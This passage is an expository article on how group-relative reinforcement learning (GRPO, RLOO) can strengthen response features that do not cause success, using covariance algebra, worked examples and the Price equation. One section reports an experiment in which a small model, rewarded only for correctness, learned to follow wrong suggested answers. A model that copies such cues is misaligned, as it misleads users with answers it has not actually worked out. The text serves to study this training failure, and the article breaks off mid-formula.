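# When reinforcement learning with group-relative baselines strengthens response features that do not cause success

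## What is a group-relative baseline, and what does it mean for a feature not to cause success?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a stage of language model training in which the model writes responses to problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with test suites. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the successful ones more probable. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and developers now use it routinely to build models that reason at length before answering.

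Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and the company later used it to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average, which is the group-relative baseline. Because the algorithm strengthens or weakens a response as a whole, it slightly strengthens everything in a successful response, including both the step that solved the problem and any phrasing that happened to appear with it. Over many groups, the accidental gains sometimes cancel out and sometimes accumulate.

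### From a grade to an update

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces that response. The grader returns a reward $r(y)$ of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, but the grader returns only a number, with no hint as to how the parameters should change. The REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this with a small piece of calculus. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$,

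$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The right-hand side describes how to update the parameters. We sample a response, find the direction in parameter space that would make it more probable, and step in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward.

With rewards of 0 and 1 this raw version gives successes a weight of 1 and failures no weight at all. It is correct on average but very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled response, the average update stays the same, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one:

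$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A natural choice for $b$ is the model's expected reward on that prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to estimate it. Group methods sample $G$ responses and use their rewards instead. The weight that a response then receives is its advantage, and there are two common formulas for it. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models, compares each response with the average of the others:

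$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

GRPO compares it with the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the estimator exactly unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the updates with and without that reward in the baseline differ only by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, which amounts to a slightly different learning rate. By contrast, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

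Suppose three of the eight responses in a group succeed. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$.

| Weight | Each of the 3 successes | Each of the 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| RLOO | +0.714 | −0.429 |
| GRPO | +1.291 | −0.775 |

The bottom row matches the closed form in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026). In a group with $n^+$ successes and $n^-$ failures, each success receives an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ and each failure receives $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$. Rare successes therefore receive larger advantages. A single success among sixteen responses receives about 3.87, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group.

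In every row, the weights of the eight responses sum to zero. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model.

### One weight for the whole response

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

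The advantage multiplies the entire sum, so each token of a success in the example group gets the same +1.291, whether it belongs to the opening pleasantry, the decisive substitution or the final answer. This leaves aside the division by response length and the clipping of large probability changes in the original GRPO objective. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) state this as a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* and note that it covers "irrelevant preamble and filler". As Wang and colleagues observe, the formula also gives a correct guess the same weight as a correct deduction in the same group. On a question with four options, sixteen pure guesses yield four correct answers on average.

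Mishra and colleagues call this a failure of credit assignment. Ahmadian and colleagues see much less wrong with it. Because the grader scores only complete responses, they treat each one as a single action, and their simple REINFORCE-style methods beat PPO on tasks with rewards learned from human preferences. Both positions are defensible because they concern different things. Within one response, the algorithm does not distinguish the useful step from the filler. But the same filler also appears in failed responses, where its weight is negative, and a theorem about the tokens of one response does not determine the net effect across responses.

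### Three meanings of "did not cause success"

A feature is a property that a response either has or lacks, such as containing a certain phrase. The indicator $f(y)$ equals 1 if the response $y$ has the feature and 0 otherwise. The feature's probability under the model is the average of $f(y)$ over sampled responses. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses a more general version, a numerical score for any "trait", and uses the term "hitchhiking" for cases where training shifts a trait that the reward does not explicitly target.

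"Does not explicitly target" is one of at least three ways to say that a feature didn't cause success. People often conflate them, so it helps to define a separate test for each.

Under the grading test, a feature does not cause success if the grading rule does not check for it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of the model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, was rewarded for a correct final answer and for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. The rule did not check the reasoning itself. The test therefore classes the algebra that solved the problem as irrelevant, along with a stray "hmm", so it is far too broad to identify useless features.

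An experiment by Soubki and colleagues shows the same thing. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestion was right in at least half of the training questions, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate evaluation. When it was right in 10% or 25% of them, the measured effect of the suggestion stayed near zero. The reward never included agreement with the suggestion. But copying suggestions, though undesirable, did cause success in training, because a weak model does very well by copying suggestions that are right nine times in ten, and changing the chosen letter would change the grade.

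The editing test checks whether success would change if someone altered the feature and left the rest of the response alone. This is close to what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a controlled direct effect, which *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines as the difference in outcome between two settings of one variable while every other variable stays at a chosen value. For code, someone could apply the test by deleting a comment and rerunning the test suite, then doing the same with a line of the program.

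When a question has a graded final answer, the editing test should keep the other reasoning steps fixed and let the answer follow from the edited text. If the answer were also fixed, no change to the reasoning could affect the grade, and the editing test would become the same as the grading test. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach. It replaces a single token with a blank placeholder, keeps the remaining reasoning, and measures how far the model's distribution over final answers moves.

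**The continuation test** measures whether success would change if the feature were put in place and the model wrote everything after it. This is what Pearl calls the total effect, which includes any effect the feature has through the text it leads to. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) defines the necessity of a reasoning step this way, replacing the step and regenerating what follows. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on twenty reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter model. For each sentence, it compared the final answers of 100 continuations that kept the sentence with those of continuations in which the model wrote something different in its place. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations.

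The editing and continuation tests can disagree, even in sign. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill that is suspected of causing thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which promote thrombosis. Reasoning traces offer a milder case. One of Bogdan and colleagues' problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Multiplying its five digits by four gives 20, but the leading 6 needs only three binary digits, so the answer is 19. A response might contain the sentence "Let me convert this to decimal and check", followed by a correct conversion. Deleting that sentence from the finished response does no harm, but inserting it into an unfinished response that is heading for 20 might lead it to the correct answer.

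The word "wait" is a real but contested example of a feature that does not cause success. Its use rose suddenly during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that penalising "wait", "hmm" and similar words during generation barely lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark and saved about 1,000 tokens per response. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports acceptable performance after blocking such words. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences of doubt and backtracking are influential, but the findings are compatible. A model that cannot write "wait" may still recheck its work in other words, and Bogdan and colleagues measured how far the distribution of answers shifted, not how much accuracy improved.

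A feature's measured effect also depends on how it is inserted. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions, compared with resampling until the model produced text with the desired property.

The editing test defines an *incidental* feature as one that could be added or removed, with the rest of the response held fixed, without changing whether the response succeeds. Because this test applies to the finished response, its result is more stable than that of the continuation test, which can change whenever training changes what the model tends to write next. The continuation test corresponds to a token's *conditional advantage*, which is how much choosing that token, given the text so far, changes the expected reward when the model writes the rest. An incidental feature can still have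 a positive conditional advantage, as the sentence about converting to decimal might, and strengthening such a feature is not a mistake.

### A running example

Suppose a model responds to a single prompt with strategy A half the time and strategy B the other half. Strategy A succeeds 80% of the time and strategy B 20%. A stock phrase appears in 90% of the A responses and 10% of the B responses.

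| Response | Share of all responses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, with the phrase | 45% | 80% |
| A, without the phrase | 5% | 80% |
| B, with the phrase | 5% | 20% |
| B, without the phrase | 45% | 20% |

The phrase is incidental because, within each strategy, the success rate is the same with or without it, and deleting it from a finished response never changes the grade. Across strategies, however, responses that contain the phrase succeed 74% of the time (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, divided by 0.5), compared with 26% for responses that lack it. Soubki and colleagues built a simulation with the same structure, in which a hidden "quality" influences both the reward and a trait that has no effect on the reward.

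The table does not specify where in the response the phrase appears. If the model writes it after committing to a strategy, the phrase is also useless by the continuation test. If the phrase comes first and the model tends to continue with A after it, inserting it would raise the success rate.

### A rise in one run and a rise in expectation

Suppose a different phrase has no connection with success. In the group with three successes and five failures, if the phrase happens to appear in two successes and one failure, the GRPO weights on the responses containing it add up to 2 × 1.291 − 0.775, or about +1.81, and the update strengthens the phrase. If it happens to appear in three failures and no successes, the total is about −2.32, and the update weakens it. The total averages zero over all the ways the phrase could be distributed among the eight responses.

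A feature rises in expectation when its probability goes up on average over all the groups that the same starting model could have drawn. A single training run reflects only one sequence of draws, so a feature can rise in it by chance. Larger groups and more prompts bring each update closer to the average. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used sixteen responses to each of 32 questions per step. But a run consists of thousands of updates, and each one changes the model that produces the next group, so an early chance rise can make further rises more likely.

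Runs of the same training method can have very different results. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the better move is to switch to another. In one condition, with groups of 64 attempts, three of ten runs learned to switch. Across the study, most runs learned the habit for all nine tested rules or for none, so an average over those ten runs would describe hardly any of them. Switching was the right move, so the other seven runs' failure to learn it isn't evidence that it was useless. Similarly, if a phrase becomes more common in a single run, that doesn't show that the training method favours it. Showing that requires either a derivation or repeated runs from the same starting model.

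## When do the updates to a feature cancel on average?

Consider one prompt and an idealised training step. The model has a probability $\pi(y)$ for every possible response, and the step multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the response's advantage $A(y)$:

$$\pi'(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta A(y)}}{Z}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls the strength of the reweighting, and $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. The formula comes from the natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001. Ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the parameters move, while the natural gradient measures it by how much the model's output probabilities change. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the natural gradient gives exactly this reweighting when the model is a table with a separate adjustable score for every option, and *Nearly Minimax-Optimal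 Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) states the method using the same formula. A language model's responses share parameters, so the formula only approximates real training, but it leads to a rule that is simple enough to reason with.

### The covariance rule

For a small step, $e^{\eta A} \approx 1 + \eta A$, and the probability of each response changes by about $\eta\,\pi(y)\,(A(y) - \mathbb{E}[A])$. Adding this up over the responses that have a feature $f$ gives the change in the feature's probability $q$:

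$$\Delta q \approx \eta \sum_y \pi(y)\, f(y)\,\big(A(y)-\mathbb{E}[A]\big) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(f, A) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(f, r).$$

The last equality holds because the advantage here is the reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant does not change a covariance. In a large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation amounts to using a different $\eta$ for each prompt.

Let $p_1$ be the success rate of responses with the feature and $p_0$ the success rate of responses without it. Then

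$$\text{Cov}(f,r) = \mathbb{E}[fr] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[r] = q\,p_1 - q\,\big(q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0\big) = q(1-q)(p_1-p_0).$$

In the running example, half of the responses contain the stock phrase, and these succeed 74% of the time, compared with 26% for the rest. The within-prompt covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.12, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the share of responses containing the phrase from 50% to about 51.2%. This happens even though the phrase does not cause success, because the formula uses the two success rates without accounting for why they differ.

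The updates to a feature cancel on average when $p_1 = p_0$, meaning that responses to the same prompt succeed equally often with and without it. (The change is also zero if every response has the feature or none does, since there is then nothing to reweight.) For the idealised step this is more than a small-step approximation. With rewards of 0 and 1, the step multiplies the feature's odds, $q/(1-q)$, by

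$$\frac{1+p_1(e^{\eta}-1)}{1+p_0(e^{\eta}-1)},$$

which is exactly 1 when the two rates are equal, however large the step. The step also changes both success rates by the same amount in that case, so a feature that cancels at the start of idealised training goes on cancelling.

The factor $q(1-q)$ affects how fast a feature's frequency changes. It is 0.25 for a feature in half of the responses and about 0.01 for a feature in 1% of them. With the same gap of 48 percentage points, a step of 0.1 would raise the rarer feature's frequency from 1% to only about 1.05%. Relative to its starting frequency, though, the rarer feature grows faster than the common one.

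### Baselines change the noise

This cancellation occurs even without a baseline to give failures negative weights. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, failures cause no update, and a successful response that contains the phrase makes the phrase more likely. But because probabilities sum to one, strengthening a successful response that lacks the phrase makes the phrase less likely.

Suppose the model succeeds on an easy prompt 80% of the time and writes a phrase in 90% of its responses, whether or not they succeed. One adjustable number $u$ determines the phrase's probability, through $q = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $u$ is $1-q = 0.1$ for a response with the phrase and $-q = -0.9$ for one without. Under raw rewards, the 72% of responses that succeed with the phrase contribute 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072 to the average update, and the 8% that succeed without it contribute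 0.08 × (−0.9) = −0.072. The total is zero, even though no response has a negative weight, because successes without the phrase are nine times rarer but each has nine times as large an effect on $u$.

As with the full gradient, subtracting a baseline $b$ that does not depend on the response leaves the average unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)(f-q)\big] = \text{Cov}(f,r) - b\,\mathbb{E}[f-q] = \text{Cov}(f,r).$$

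The choice of $b$ affects only how widely individual pushes scatter around that average. On the easy prompt:

| Baseline | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Average push on the phrase | Variance of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0720 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 0.8 (the prompt's own success rate) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.0144 |

So filler unrelated to success gains nothing on average, with or without a baseline, even though each successful response reinforces the filler it contains, as Mishra and colleagues point out.

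Two baselines with the same average update can produce very different training runs. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with fixed rewards. In one problem the options paid 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1, so the weights were 2 and 1 and the learner reinforced whatever it had just chosen. Out of 100 runs, the share that became stuck on the option that paid 0 rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased.

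The baseline can affect which option a policy settles on even when the variance of the updates stays the same. In a problem with three options, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that give updates of identical variance, one half a point above the variance-minimising value and the other half a point below. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, while some runs with the lower one settled on the second best. This happened because a low baseline gives most choices a positive weight, so options chosen early become more likely to be chosen again. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the expected reward as the baseline can guarantee that natural-gradient methods that learn from samples converge to the best policy, and attributes this mainly to less aggressive updates.

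Baseline invariance therefore applies only to the next update, averaged over the samples that the current model could draw. The baseline can still affect where a run ends up. With raw rewards, a useless phrase that happens to appear in an early success is more likely to become self-reinforcing than with a baseline.

### What a sampled group measures

The invariance argument requires a baseline that does not depend on the response, but GRPO's depends on it slightly because the group mean includes the response's own reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, compares this to being "graded on a curve that includes your own score".

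To see the effect, take $G$ independent responses and compute the average of weight times feature, leaving out the division by the standard deviation:

$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r)\,f_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i f_i - \bar r\,\bar f.$$

The first sum has expectation $\mathbb{E}[rf]$. The product $\bar r\,\bar f$ contains $G^2$ pairings of a reward with a feature. In $G$ of them the reward and the feature belong to the same response, so the expectation is $\mathbb{E}[rf]$. In the other $G(G-1)$ they belong to different, independent responses, and the expectation is $\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[f]$. Subtracting gives

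$$\mathbb{E}[\hat C] = \mathbb{E}[rf] - \frac{1}{G}\mathbb{E}[rf] - \Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{G}\Big)\,\text{Cov}(f,r).$$

*Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for graphics processors, derives the same factor for the whole gradient. The terms that pair one response with another response's reward average to zero, so the gradient shrinks on average only because each response's own reward is included in the baseline.

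In the running example, the expected value is 0.06 for groups of two, 0.105 for groups of eight and about 0.118 for groups of 64, compared with the true covariance of 0.12. The factor is the same for every feature, so it can't reverse the direction of an update or stop a feature's updates from cancelling on average.

Leave-one-out removes the factor. In the group with three successes and five failures, the baseline is 2/7 for each success and 3/7 for each failure. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that using different baselines within one group is valid because each response's baseline is still independent of that response.

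A result by Zhou and colleagues makes it easier to see what the group comparison measures. They prove that the leave-one-out gradient equals an average over all pairs of responses in the group. Applied to a feature, each pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,(f_i - f_j)(r_i - r_j).$$

A pair of responses counts only if they differ in both the feature and the outcome. It contributes +½ if the response with the feature succeeded and −½ if that response failed. Suppose a phrase appears in two of the three successes and one of the five failures. Eight pairs contribute +½ (two successes with the phrase times four failures without it), one contributes −½, and the other 19 of the 28 contribute nothing, so the estimate is (8 − 1)/2 ÷ 28 = 0.125. The updates cancel on average when positive and negative pairs are equally common over many groups.

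### Easy prompts and hard prompts

All of these pairs come from the same prompt. This matters because a feature can correlate strongly with reward across a training set but not at all within any one prompt.

Suppose training also includes a hard prompt, on which the model succeeds 20% of the time and writes the phrase in 10% of its responses, again regardless of success. If training uses the easy and hard prompts equally often, half of all responses contain the phrase. Those responses succeed 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the rest succeed 26% of the time. These are the figures from the running example, with its two strategies turned into two prompts. The pooled covariance is again 0.12, but the expected update to the phrase is now zero, because the phrase is unrelated to success on each prompt and so its expected update is zero on each.

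The pooled covariance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(f,r) = \underbrace{\text{Cov}_x(q_x,\, s_x)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}(f,r \mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}},$$

where $q_x$ is the phrase's frequency on prompt $x$ and $s_x$ is the success rate. With the easy and hard prompts, the between-prompt part is 0.12 and the within-prompt part is zero. With two strategies on a single prompt, it is the reverse. Only the within-prompt part contributes to the expected update.

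The updates still cancel on average if the baseline is a single constant for all prompts, although the weights can then be misleading. With a baseline of 0.5, responses that contain the phrase have an average weight of +0.24 and responses that lack it have −0.24, so adding up the weights would suggest that training favours the phrase. But on the easy prompt, the phrase-free responses also have a positive average weight (+0.3), and each of them lowers the phrase's probability nine times as much as a response with the phrase raises it. The same happens on the hard prompt with the signs reversed. When each prompt has its own baseline, the weights on the phrase average zero on each prompt, and adding them up gives the right answer.

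The same mistake is easy to make with training logs. A search for phrases that go with high reward will turn up many that do so only because the model uses them more on easy questions. Computing the gap in success rates separately for each prompt, multiplying it by $q_x(1-q_x)$ and then averaging over prompts gives a better estimate of the pressure on a phrase.

### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have used the same algebra since 1970, when George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose type $i$ makes up a fraction $q_i$ of a population, has trait value $z_i$ and has fitness $w_i$, meaning its contribution to the next generation. Its descendants make up a fraction $q_i w_i/\bar w$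 of that generation, and their trait value may differ from their parents' by $\Delta z_i$. The average trait then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i q_i\frac{w_i}{\bar w}(z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum_i q_i z_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance is the part due to some types reproducing more than others, and the expectation is the part due to imperfect inheritance, such as mutation.

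In the idealised training step, each possible response is a type, its probability is its share of the population, and its fitness is $e^{\eta r}$. A response that contains a phrase still contains it after the update, so there is no mutation and the last term is zero. This leaves $\Delta q = \text{Cov}(w, f)/\bar w$. This equation holds for steps of any size and reduces to the covariance rule for small steps.

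Prompts correspond to groups within a population, but a prompt does not become more common in training when the model does well on it, because the developer decides how often each prompt appears. Okasha and Otsuka's *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* uses altruism to show what happens when successful groups do multiply. Altruists do worse than their neighbours within each group, but groups with many altruists leave more descendants than other groups, so altruism can spread if this between-group effect is large enough. Training on a fixed mix of prompts has no such effect, so a feature that lowers success within every prompt will become less common in idealised training, however strongly it correlates with success across prompts.

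Okasha and Otsuka mainly warn that a covariance between a trait and fitness does not show that the trait causes the fitness, since both may be effects of a common cause. They use the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between *selection for* a trait, when differences in the trait cause differences in fitness, and *selection of* a trait, when the two merely go together. Sober illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, there is selection for smallness and selection of green balls. In the running example, there is selection for strategy A and selection of the stock phrase.

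Biologists try to separate the two with regression. Frank describes Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold's method, which predicts fitness from several traits at once. It divides the change in a trait into a direct part, given by the trait's own coefficient, and a part due to correlated traits. For the stock phrase, the direct part is zero by construction, and the whole 0.12 comes from the phrase's correlation with the strategy. The method works only if the analyst has measured the right correlated traits. If the regression omits strategy, it attributes the strategy's effect to the phrase.

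A feature can have zero covariance with success even when it helps. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem go well and half go badly, and the model adds a check to 80% of the bad attempts and 20% of the good ones. Checking raises the success rate by 30 percentage points on both kinds, from 10% to 40% on bad attempts and from 60% to 90% on good ones. Responses with a check then succeed 50% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9), and so do responses without one (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6). Idealised training would therefore leave the overall frequency of checking unchanged. Checks would become more common within each kind of attempt, but bad attempts, which contain most of the checks, would become rarer, and the two changes would cancel exactly.

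### Where the rule stops being exact

In the idealised step, reinforcing one response leaves the relative odds of all the others unchanged. The covariance rule depends on this property, which real updates don't have.

Even a model with a separate score for each response departs from the rule if training uses the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient moves each score in proportion to the response's advantage, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows in an analysis of language model training. The ordinary gradient moves it in proportion to $\pi(y)A(y)$, which is the form that *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives. The change in a feature's probability then becomes

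$$\Delta q \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(f,\ \pi A).$$

Responses that the model already favours now count for more, so equal success rates no longer guarantee cancellation.

If a single number $u$ controls the phrase and nothing else, as on the easy prompt, the ordinary gradient gives $\Delta q \approx \eta\,[q(1-q)]^2\,(p_1-p_0)$. Equal success rates still produce no change, but the frequency of a phrase that appears in 1% of responses changes about a hundred times more slowly than under the natural gradient, so rare features can appear unchanged for a long time.

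In a neural network, the parameters that influence a phrase influence many other things as well. For any model with smooth probabilities and a small ordinary gradient step, the first-order change is

$$\Delta q \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta q \cdot \nabla_\theta J.$$

The average update to a feature is the inner product of two directions in parameter space: the direction that most increases the feature and the direction that most increases expected reward. Updates cancel on average when these directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, the feature will change on average even when responses succeed equally often with and without it. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) expands the same inner product token by token, so each token's change depends partly on the weights of other tokens in the batch.

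Baseline invariance carries over to this general case, but it can fail with some optimisers. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law* (Frank, 2025) fits such methods into one formula, in which a matrix $M$ rescales the gradient before the step and a separate term accounts for momentum. Without momentum, the change in a feature is $\eta\,\nabla q^{\top} M\,\nabla J$. The matrix is the identity for ordinary gradient ascent and the inverse of the Fisher information for the natural gradient. For Adam, it is diagonal and depends on the size of recent gradients, including their noise. A baseline that reduces noise can therefore change the average step by changing how Adam scales the steps of different parameters.

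The closest test of how well a covariance rule predicts real training concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is the average of $-\log \pi$, so the covariance rule applies with the log-probability in place of a feature, and entropy should fall when the tokens with high advantages were already likely. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and several variants, recording the actual changes in entropy along with the covariances for both the natural and the ordinary gradient. The rank correlations between the predicted and actual changes were generally small. Jin and colleagues suspect that the AdamW optimizer is the cause, since the derivations assume plain gradient steps, but they did not test this. Noise in the individual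 measurements could also account for some of the mismatch.

A coarser prediction was much more accurate. Jin and colleagues reasoned from the gradients that training on tokens with positive advantages lowers entropy, while training on tokens with negative advantages keeps it up. Entropy ended at about 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages, and at about 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with non-positive advantages. This suggests that simple gradient arguments predict the direction of a large, sustained effect more reliably than the size of a single step. The same is probably true of predictions based on a feature's within-prompt covariance.

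## How does a successful strategy carry an incidental feature with it?

In the running example, training strengthens the stock phrase although it does nothing to earn the reward. The phrase appears in 90% of the A responses, which succeed 80% of the time, and in 10% of the B responses, which succeed 20% of the time. This gives the phrase and success a covariance of 0.12, which disappears among responses that use the same strategy.

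The formula that split the covariance into parts between and within prompts works for strategies too. If $a$ is the share of responses that use strategy A, then

$$\text{Cov}(f,r) = \underbrace{a(1-a)(0.9-0.1)(0.8-0.2)}_{\text{between strategies}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{within strategies}} = 0.48\,a(1-a).$$

At $a = 0.5$ this is 0.12. The covariance arises entirely because the strategy affects both the phrase and success. If the phrase were equally common in both strategies, or if both succeeded equally often, one of the bracketed differences would be zero and training would not reinforce the phrase.

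A harmful feature can still become more common if it shares a strong enough cause with features that help. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* gives an example from Darwin's finches. Of 634 birds that biologists measured in 1976, only 15% survived to 1977, and the survivors were heavier than average, with longer and deeper bills. Regression showed that selection directly favoured heavier birds and deeper bills but, if anything, weakly favoured shorter bills. The next generation still had longer bills, because bill length shares much of its genetic basis with weight and bill depth.

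Suppose the stock phrase lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points within each strategy. The gap in success rate between responses with and without it shrinks from 48 points to 38, and the covariance from 0.12 to 0.095, so the phrase still becomes more common at first. Once strategy A has displaced B, the phrase no longer gains from its association with A, but A responses without it still succeed 10 points more often, so training favours them. If these success rates stay fixed, idealised training with steps of 0.1 takes the phrase from 50% of responses to a peak of about 80% after some 65 steps, then back down to 50% after about 220. Stopping at the peak would leave the harmful phrase in most of the model's responses.

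### How far the phrase can rise

How common the harmless phrase becomes depends on what training can change. If training can move the model from B to A but cannot make either strategy succeed more often, A eventually replaces B completely. The phrase's frequency is $0.1 + 0.8a$, so it approaches 90%, the rate at which A responses contain it. The rise slows because the covariance shrinks as B becomes rare. With steps of 0.1, A reaches 90% of responses after about 37 steps and 99% after about 77, when 89% of responses contain the phrase.

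Now suppose that training can reweight every possible response separately, as in the idealised step. Each successful response gets the same multiplier and each failure gets a smaller one. Failures eventually vanish, while the successes keep their original proportions to one another. Initially, 40% of all responses are successes that use A and 10% are successes that use B. The phrase appears in 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37% of all responses as part of a success, and successes make up 50%, so its limit is 37/50, or 74%. (This equals the phrase's success rate only because half of all responses contain the phrase and half succeed.)

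| | Start | Limit if each strategy's success rate is fixed | Limit if training can reweight every response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of strategy A | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Success rate of A | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Success rate of B | 20% | B no longer occurs | 100% |
| Overall success rate | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Share of responses with the phrase | 50% | 90% | 74% |

The phrase stops at the lower figure because B also improves. Once the failing B responses are gone, B succeeds as often as A, so training no longer favors A. Both versions of training start with the same covariance of 0.12, so they could not be told apart from the first few updates.

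Theorists have derived both limits for training that penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Its solution for GRPO multiplies the reference probabilities of all successes on a prompt by one factor and those of all failures by another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same kind of result for KL-penalised reinforcement learning in general. If the final success rate is $p^*$, the phrase appears in $0.26 + 0.48p^*$ of responses, which approaches 74% as $p^*$ approaches 1.

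Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that each reasoning pattern has a fixed success rate. The best policy then chooses pattern $k$, with success rate $s_k$, with probability

$$\pi^*(k) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(k)\,e^{s_k/\beta},$$

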